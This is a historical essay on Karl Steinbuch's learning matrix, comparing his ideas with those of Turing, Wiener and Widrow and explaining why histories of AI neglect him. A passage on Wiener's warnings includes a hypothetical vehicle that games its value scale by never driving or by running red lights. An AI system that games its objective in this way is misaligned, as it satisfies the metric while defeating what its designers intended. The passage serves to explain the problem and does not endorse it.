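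Besides pointing out similarities, the method could suggest an explanation for both a fault in a machine and a disorder in a person. In the late 1940s Henry Singleton, a doctoral student at MIT, designed a small three-wheeled cart with photocells and two feedback circuits. It could seek light like a moth or flee from it like a bedbug. The researchers also wanted it to reproduce human tremors. If a controller corrects too strongly or too late, the machine overshoots its target, corrects in the opposite direction and overshoots again. Wiener and his colleagues suspected that a similar failure makes some patients' hands shake when they reach for an object.

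Steinbuch shared this ambition for a single theory but gave feedback a smaller role. His basic description of mental functions does not mention feedback, and the simplest learning matrix does not need it. Once the operator has finished teaching, the matrix receives no signal about whether its answers are right. Widrow's Adaline, which adjusts itself in response to its errors, is closer to Wiener's idea. Steinbuch did address feedback elsewhere, in his learning-matrix dipole, which adapts to the outside world, and in a 15-page chapter on control in the 1971 edition of *Automat und Mensch*.

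Steinbuch's materialism is compatible with Wiener's view of information. Steinbuch wanted a purely physical explanation of the mind. Wiener declared in *Cybernetics* (1948) that "information is information, not matter or energy" and that no materialism could survive without admitting it, as Rudolf Stichweh notes in *Automaten*. A message can stay the same when it passes from ink to electrical pulses, but in each case it depends on how something physical is arranged. Steinbuch's thesis of cybernetics covers the arrangement of the parts, so he did not have to treat information as a substance.

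Steinbuch and Wiener also had similar ideas about memory. Wiener wanted the elements that change when a system stores something to also help steer its current operation, rather than form an archive it consults now and then. The crossing points of Steinbuch's learning matrix fit this description, since they store what the matrix has learned and also produce its answers. There is no evidence that Steinbuch got the idea from Wiener.

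### War, work and government

Wiener worried about his own science from the beginning. He wrote in *Cybernetics* that the founders of the field could only hand it over to the existing world, "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He recommended concentrating on physiology and psychology, which he considered remote from war and exploitation. He had already publicly refused, in 1947, to do any more work that might serve the military.

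Wiener also feared for people's jobs. The first industrial revolution had devalued manual labour, and he expected the new machines to devalue routine mental work. In December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and raised the possibility of machines that govern. Von Herrmann writes that Wiener discussed the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but thought human behaviour too varied for machines to predict adequately.

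Steinbuch did not follow Wiener on military work. Wiener had been afraid of what soldiers would do with such research, but Steinbuch's institute took money from the defence ministry, and he was afraid of losing it. In July 1967 the newspaper *Badische Neueste Nachrichten* reported that cuts to the defence budget endangered the institute's research. According to its headline, which Aumann cites, Steinbuch warned that giving up research on data processing would threaten the competitiveness of German industry.

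His wider social criticism was similar. In *Falsch programmiert* ("Wrongly Programmed", 1968), he attacked society for failing in the present and in the face of the future. Heinz Zemanek later wrote that Steinbuch wanted to show his readers that people contradicted themselves by using technology to make their lives more comfortable while rejecting it as part of their culture. Steinbuch thought ignorance of technology was dangerous.

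That does not make him indifferent to the risks. A West German commentator remarked in 1968 that the humane use of knowledge, with all its dangers, was a recurring theme in *Automat und Mensch* and *Die informierte Gesellschaft* ("The Informed Society", 1966). In his 1971 article, Steinbuch also wrote about preparing people for more intelligent computers, but that is a separate question from whether anyone should build them or how to keep them under control. Aumann reports no warning from him like the one Wiener gave in 1960.

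### Machines that surprise their designers

All three men believed a learning machine could do things its designer had not foreseen. Turing used this idea to answer Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage. She said it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to do.

Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had not worked out the consequences of what he had told them. Knowing the rules does not mean knowing everything that follows from them. A critic might attribute the surprise to the observer's imagination and not to the machine, but Turing answered that being surprised by another person or a book takes just as much imagination.

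This shows that a designer can be ignorant of what a machine will do, but Lovelace was asking for more than that. An engineer may fail to predict when a badly made bridge will collapse, but that doesn't make the bridge original. Turing's stronger argument is based on learning. The teacher of a child machine will often know very little about what happens inside it, and what the machine can do will depend on its education as well as its original program.

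Steinbuch made a bolder prediction in 1962, that automata would develop programs their designer had never thought of. He expected them to improve "beyond all known functions" and compared the process to how organisms had evolved their mental abilities.

Turing had drawn the same comparison in 1950. In his version, the structure of the child machine corresponds to heredity, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection. He expected this to work faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help. Steinbuch was attracted by the prospect of an automaton that would do more of this work itself.

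Wiener saw the same ability as a reason for caution. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers" and could therefore be both effective and dangerous. One of his examples was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel. Wiener granted that we might eventually understand everything such a machine does, but he warned that it works so fast that we may understand too late, just as a driver may see a wall only when it is too late to brake.

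Wiener illustrated the other half of the problem with stories in which magic does exactly what people ask. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and does not know how to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we have given it the purpose we really want. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he added that some people would gladly leave a decision to a machine to avoid responsibility for the result.

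West Germans could read about this fear in German. *Der Mensch und die Kybernetik* (2023), a reissue of an older magazine article, mentions Wiener's concern that the thinking machine could force humanity into the role of the sorcerer's apprentice. It also mentions "Denkgerät" ("thinking device"), a term suggested by Steinbuch's assistant Helmar Frank. Wiener's warning was thus circulating close to Karlsruhe, but this does not establish whether Steinbuch took notice of it.

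Samuel rejected the warning in a reply published later in 1960. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out the intentions of the people who program it. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines that the draughts program wants to win as a person does, but not to the story of the monkey's paw, in which the harm comes from the couple's own badly chosen wish.

Wiener's argument applies to the scale of values in Steinbuch's dipole. Suppose the engineer wants a vehicle that drives safely and gives it a scale that penalises only collisions. The vehicle can get a perfect score by never leaving the garage. If the engineer then adds a large reward for speed, the vehicle may learn to drive through red lights whenever the road is clear. The engineer foresaw neither solution, but both are improvements by the given scale.

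Steinbuch's 1959 design included a partial safeguard, because the automaton first tests its actions in an internal model. But this guards only against consequences that the model includes and the scale of values counts as bad, and he had said himself that the models would have to be simple. In the 1962 passage that Aumann quotes, Steinbuch looks forward to unforeseen ways of functioning without asking how the designer would recognise a bad one.

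## How do German and Anglo-American histories of AI treat him?

Turing and Wiener are established figures in the history of AI, but Steinbuch's place in it depends on who is writing. Fellow engineers have praised him as a forgotten pioneer, while historians have treated him mainly as a figure in West German cybernetics. Specialists in associative memory still cite his learning matrix.

### The tributes

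In the title of his 1995 article, the electrical engineer Wolfgang Hilberg called Steinbuch an unjustly forgotten pioneer of artificial neural systems. Hilberg defended the learning matrix as a usable technical system and, according to Aumann, considered it technically at least equal to the early American networks. He singled out Steinbuch's layered structures, which he thought already amounted to "a highly nonlinear system".

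Layers matter because a single matrix cannot make certain distinctions. Suppose two lamps can each be on or off, and a machine has to report whether they are in the same state. Each lamp is on in half of the "same" examples and half of the "different" ones, so the frequencies in a single matrix are identical for both answers. With two matrices, the first can learn the four combinations of lamps as four separate meanings, and the second can learn which of the four count as "same". A single Adaline also fails, because no weighted sum of the two inputs separates the answers. Hilberg therefore had a point, but in this example the operator has to label the four combinations for the first matrix, and it is harder for a machine to find such intermediate categories without help.

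In their 2005 obituary, Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen called Steinbuch a pioneer of artificial neural networks and "the father of German Computer Science". They compared him with Konrad Zuse, who built a program-controlled computing machine around 1936 and is also celebrated in Germany but little known abroad. All three had personal reasons to admire Steinbuch. Hartenstein had been one of his first graduate students at Karlsruhe, Widrow was a friend, and Hecht-Nielsen had developed ideas from the learning matrix. The obituary cites two of Hecht-Nielsen's publications as evidence that Steinbuch's view of learning was "likely correct". Widrow's praise carries more weight because he had designed a competing machine.

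They also called *Automat und Mensch* the world's first monograph on neural networks. The dates partly support this, because the book appeared in 1961 and Frank Rosenblatt's *Principles of Neurodynamics* in 1962. But Rosenblatt had already devoted a laboratory report to his perceptron in 1958, so the claim is true only if reports don't count as monographs.

A bigger problem with calling *Automat und Mensch* a monograph on neural networks is that its subjects range from logical circuits to character recognition. Even in the 1971 edition, the chapter that covers the learning matrix takes up only about a tenth of the pages. It is more accurate to say that Steinbuch wrote an early book that includes neural networks, which is still a considerable achievement.

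### Cybernetics or artificial intelligence?

Aumann uses the learning matrix as a case study of how science and engineering depended on each other in cybernetics. He credits Steinbuch more for the people who gathered around the device than for the device itself. Steinbuch supervised 29 doctoral theses in the 1960s and had 27 researchers at his institute by 1970. His meetings on learning machines, which began in July 1960, helped form a circle of engineers working on pattern recognition. In 1976 that field got its own association, the Deutsche Arbeitsgemeinschaft Mustererkennung.

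Hans Marko, a communications engineer who had attended the first Karlsruhe meeting, wrote a short history of the association in 1992. He described Steinbuch's matrix as the first attempt to build a system that would increase knowledge of how neural networks function. Aumann concludes that the matrix left no lasting traces in science or industry apart from the association's network of people and Steinbuch's cybernetic anthropology. That network is a large exception if it helped to establish a research field.

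Historians of AI proper start instead with AI's main research fields. From 2019 to 2023 Rudolf Seising led a project at the Deutsches Museum in Munich on the history of AI in West Germany. He chose five fields because they became important in West German AI in the 1970s and 1980s: automated theorem proving, language processing, image processing, expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to tasks such as diagnosis) and cognitive science. The project's 2023 volume has a chapter on each field but none on Steinbuch.

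Seising writes in his introduction that West German AI has no clear starting point, but he does take Steinbuch as a first way into the subject. In 1963 Steinbuch organised the tenth of the Karlsruhe meetings, where a young mathematician, Gerd Veenker, spoke about a computer program for deciding whether formulas of elementary logic are valid. Veenker's article on the program was the first West German publication on automated theorem proving, one of the project's five fields.

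The starting date depends on the definition of AI. Seising treats "Künstliche Intelligenz" as the German translation of the American term from the 1955 Dartmouth proposal. A historian looking for researchers organised under that name will find few before 18 February 1975, when about thirty people met in Bonn.

| What counts as AI | Where a West German history could begin | Steinbuch's place in it |
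|---|---|---|
| Research by people who organised under the name | The Bonn meeting of 1975 | A predecessor |
| Programs that manipulate logical symbols | Veenker's work of 1963 | The host of a conference |
| Machines for tasks that require intelligence in people | The learning matrix around 1960, or Zuse's earlier ideas about computer chess | One of the first builders |

The learning matrix is especially hard to fit into a history of the 1970s and 1980s. Steinbuch's institute had given up building it by about 1970, and neural networks returned to wide attention only in the 1980s. The learning matrix also predated the organised West German AI community and belonged to an approach that this community did not at first pursue.

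Even histories that define AI broadly can leave Steinbuch out. Hutmacher and Wendt, in *Von Menschen und Maschinen*, a 2026 article in a German psychology journal, count as AI any machine system performing tasks that normally require intelligence. Steinbuch's learning matrix fits this definition, but their technical history goes from Turing, Wiener and Zuse to Newell, Simon and Rosenblatt without mentioning him. Seising (2024), in *Von der Mannigfaltigkeit der KI-Geschichte* ("On the Diversity of AI History"), also includes Zuse and Rosenblatt but not Steinbuch. Both articles are short, and Hutmacher and Wendt admit they can give only makeshift landmarks. The omissions show that these writers do not regard Steinbuch as a landmark, even when they write in German and include other Germans.

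Seising also points out that the German word "Intelligenz" has a different range of meaning from the English "intelligence". The English word often refers to news or to obtaining it, as in "intelligence service". The German word has long meant the ability of living beings to think rationally, abstract, learn and act purposefully. "Künstliche Intelligenz" can therefore sound like a bolder claim than "artificial intelligence".

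The difference may help to explain why German academics distrusted the name. In 1985 Friedrich Bauer, the computing pioneer who dismissed the matrix as humbug, wrote that he had nothing against the methods and aims of AI and objected only to the word, because it described machines in human terms. But the linguistic argument has limits, because the Dartmouth proposal refers to learning and other features of intelligence, and so also uses the word for a mental ability. Steinbuch also put "machine intelligence" in the subtitle of a German book in 1961, and the book became a bestseller.

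### English-language histories

In *IGGI*, the project's final report, Seising and Piel (2024) write that earlier historical works always emphasized developments in the United States and Britain. Their examples include Paul Edwards's book on computers in Cold War America and Ronald Kline's article on cybernetics and the Dartmouth meeting. This focus is reasonable in works on American subjects and is misleading only when readers take them for histories of AI everywhere.

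Seising and Piel say that chronological accounts, often by participants, and philosophical approaches had dominated the field. They list books by Pamela McCorduck, Daniel Crevier, Margaret Boden and Nils Nilsson. Nilsson, himself a participant, worked at the Stanford Research Institute, and his 1974 lecture on AI in Stockholm probably encouraged Veenker to propose the Bonn meeting. Participants know best the people they worked with and the problems they considered important, so their books are valuable sources but can have a narrower view of other countries.

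These are judgements about emphasis, so they don't establish that any particular author ignores Steinbuch. An author can devote most of a history to America and still discuss the learning matrix. Even a brief mention would show that the author knew of Steinbuch and chose to give him little room.

The German literature was also thin. According to Seising and Piel, before the project it consisted of only a few surveys by participants and a 1995 sociological dissertation by Petra Ahrweiler. Existing histories of German computer science and international histories of computing omitted West German AI research. Veenker, who had worked in complete isolation in Tübingen, remained largely unknown at home and abroad. Steinbuch's case is therefore less exceptional than Hilberg's title suggests. Some of the neglect affected West German AI research as a whole, so Steinbuch's own career cannot fully explain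 it.

### Credit in technical papers

Researchers who study associative memory have been more generous. McAlister and colleagues discussed Steinbuch's matrix in 2024, and Lansner and colleagues still credited him with priority in 2026.

Neural network researchers have a practical reason to remember Steinbuch's grid, because they can still analyse it to learn how many patterns a network can store and how well it recovers them from damaged input. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the device sold or whether Steinbuch founded a school. But they credit him only for the storage principle. Their readers learn about an engineer and his early memory device, but not about his thesis that physics can in principle explain the mind.

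When neural networks came back into fashion, at least part of the literature did not give Steinbuch this credit. Aumann writes that in the mid-1980s knowledge in this field passed only from the United States to Europe, without any reference to Steinbuch. He cites a 1990 German textbook by Helge Ritter and colleagues as an example. It is telling that a German introduction to the subject left Steinbuch out, though one textbook does not prove that nobody mentioned him.

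### Why he received so little attention

Widrow and colleagues write that because Steinbuch published in German, his work on the matrix did not immediately become widely known, though an English paper partly remedied this. That paper appeared in an American engineering journal in December 1963, only two years after the German original, and the same journal published his comparison with Widrow in 1965. American specialists could therefore read about the matrix in English in the 1960s. Language can explain a delay of a few years, but it cannot explain why a German textbook left him out in 1990.

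The language barrier is a better explanation for the neglect of Steinbuch's philosophy. His two English papers deal with learning matrices and classification networks, while he set out his account of the mind in German, in *Automat und Mensch*, so an American who knew the circuits did not necessarily know the argument he had built on them.

Hilberg blamed German computer scientists, who in his view expected innovation only from the United States and read "only the Anglo-Saxon technical literature". There is some support for this. When West German universities introduced computer science degrees, the planners clearly modelled their 1969 proposal on an American curriculum from the year before. But the first West German survey of AI, which four language researchers in Bonn wrote in 1966, did not overlook Steinbuch. Although most of it concerned American work, one of the four, Hans Günter Tillmann,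 discussed Steinbuch's learning matrix along with Rosenblatt's perceptron.

Hilberg's explanation also leaves out a conflict within Germany between mathematicians and electrical engineers over control of the new discipline of computer science. The mathematicians prevailed in the 1969 proposal, and Bauer co-chaired the committee that drafted it. At Karlsruhe, Steinbuch's own university, the first chair of computer science belonged to the mathematics faculty. A communications engineer known for cybernetics was therefore poorly placed to become a founding figure, regardless of what Germans thought of American research.

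Steinbuch still contributed to the discipline by editing a three-volume handbook on information processing in the early 1960s. Its third edition was titled *Taschenbuch der Informatik* ("Handbook of Computer Science"), and two of its contributors, Robert Piloty and Wolfgang Händler, later chaired committees that planned the new degrees. Seising nevertheless considers Steinbuch of only minor importance to computer science as a university subject, because he did not follow the development of software and turned to forecasting, political advice and popular books. This is hard to reconcile with the title of "father", though less so if one separates starting the subject from building its departments, since Steinbuch was teaching it more than a decade before West Germany had a computer science department.

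Steinbuch's public writing took time away from his research, and it may also have harmed AI, the field in which historians now look for him. Seising argues that Steinbuch's exaggerated statements equating human and machine intelligence helped to discredit cybernetics. He quotes Aumann, who wrote in *Mode und Methode* ("Fashion and Method", 2009) that the gap between promises and applications made the whole theory look implausible. Seising adds that the same dislike of describing machines in human terms may have turned Bauer against AI a few years later.

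"Equating" is too strong for at least one edition of *Automat und Mensch*, in which Steinbuch said that brains and computers were alike only in their performance. But an author's reputation depends on how readers understand the book, and Steinbuch had also made large predictions that the field had not fulfilled.

Commercial and military secrecy had a more limited effect. Steinbuch restricted the first Karlsruhe meeting to his own staff and some representatives of IBM and SEL. At a conference in East Berlin in 1962, colleagues asked about the matrix to one of his assistants, who replied that he could add nothing to what was in print and that they should not expect more publications soon. Steinbuch meanwhile asked SEL's patent lawyer to examine his rights in case East Germans used the invention. Military funding later added restrictions. Aumann thinks the defence ministry's sponsorship explains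 why none of the 18 speakers at a 1971 colloquium on parallel information processing came from abroad.

Steinbuch probably lost collaborators and follow-up work because of secrecy, but secrecy cannot have hidden the principle of the matrix, which he had published in 1961. Researchers in Jena and Dresden worked with it without his institute's help, and Aumann has the impression that it attracted more interest in East Germany than in the West.

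Aumann adds a plainer reason to Hilberg's complaint. Universities did not teach the learning matrix and the computer industry did not use it, so neither students nor engineers needed to know about it. This explains more of the silence in Germany than language or secrecy does, because it applies even to people who could read everything Steinbuch had published.

Histories of AI do include work that disappointed, though. Hutmacher and Wendt cover Rosenblatt's perceptron and Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve problems of every kind, although both soon fell short of expectations. In his 2024 article, Seising presents the perceptron as a beginning of the learning systems that shape today's idea of AI. Rosenblatt's successors made his machine part of the background to their own work. Steinbuch had students and an institute, but they had moved on to programs by the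 time neural networks returned, and the Germans who then took up the subject learned it from American sources.
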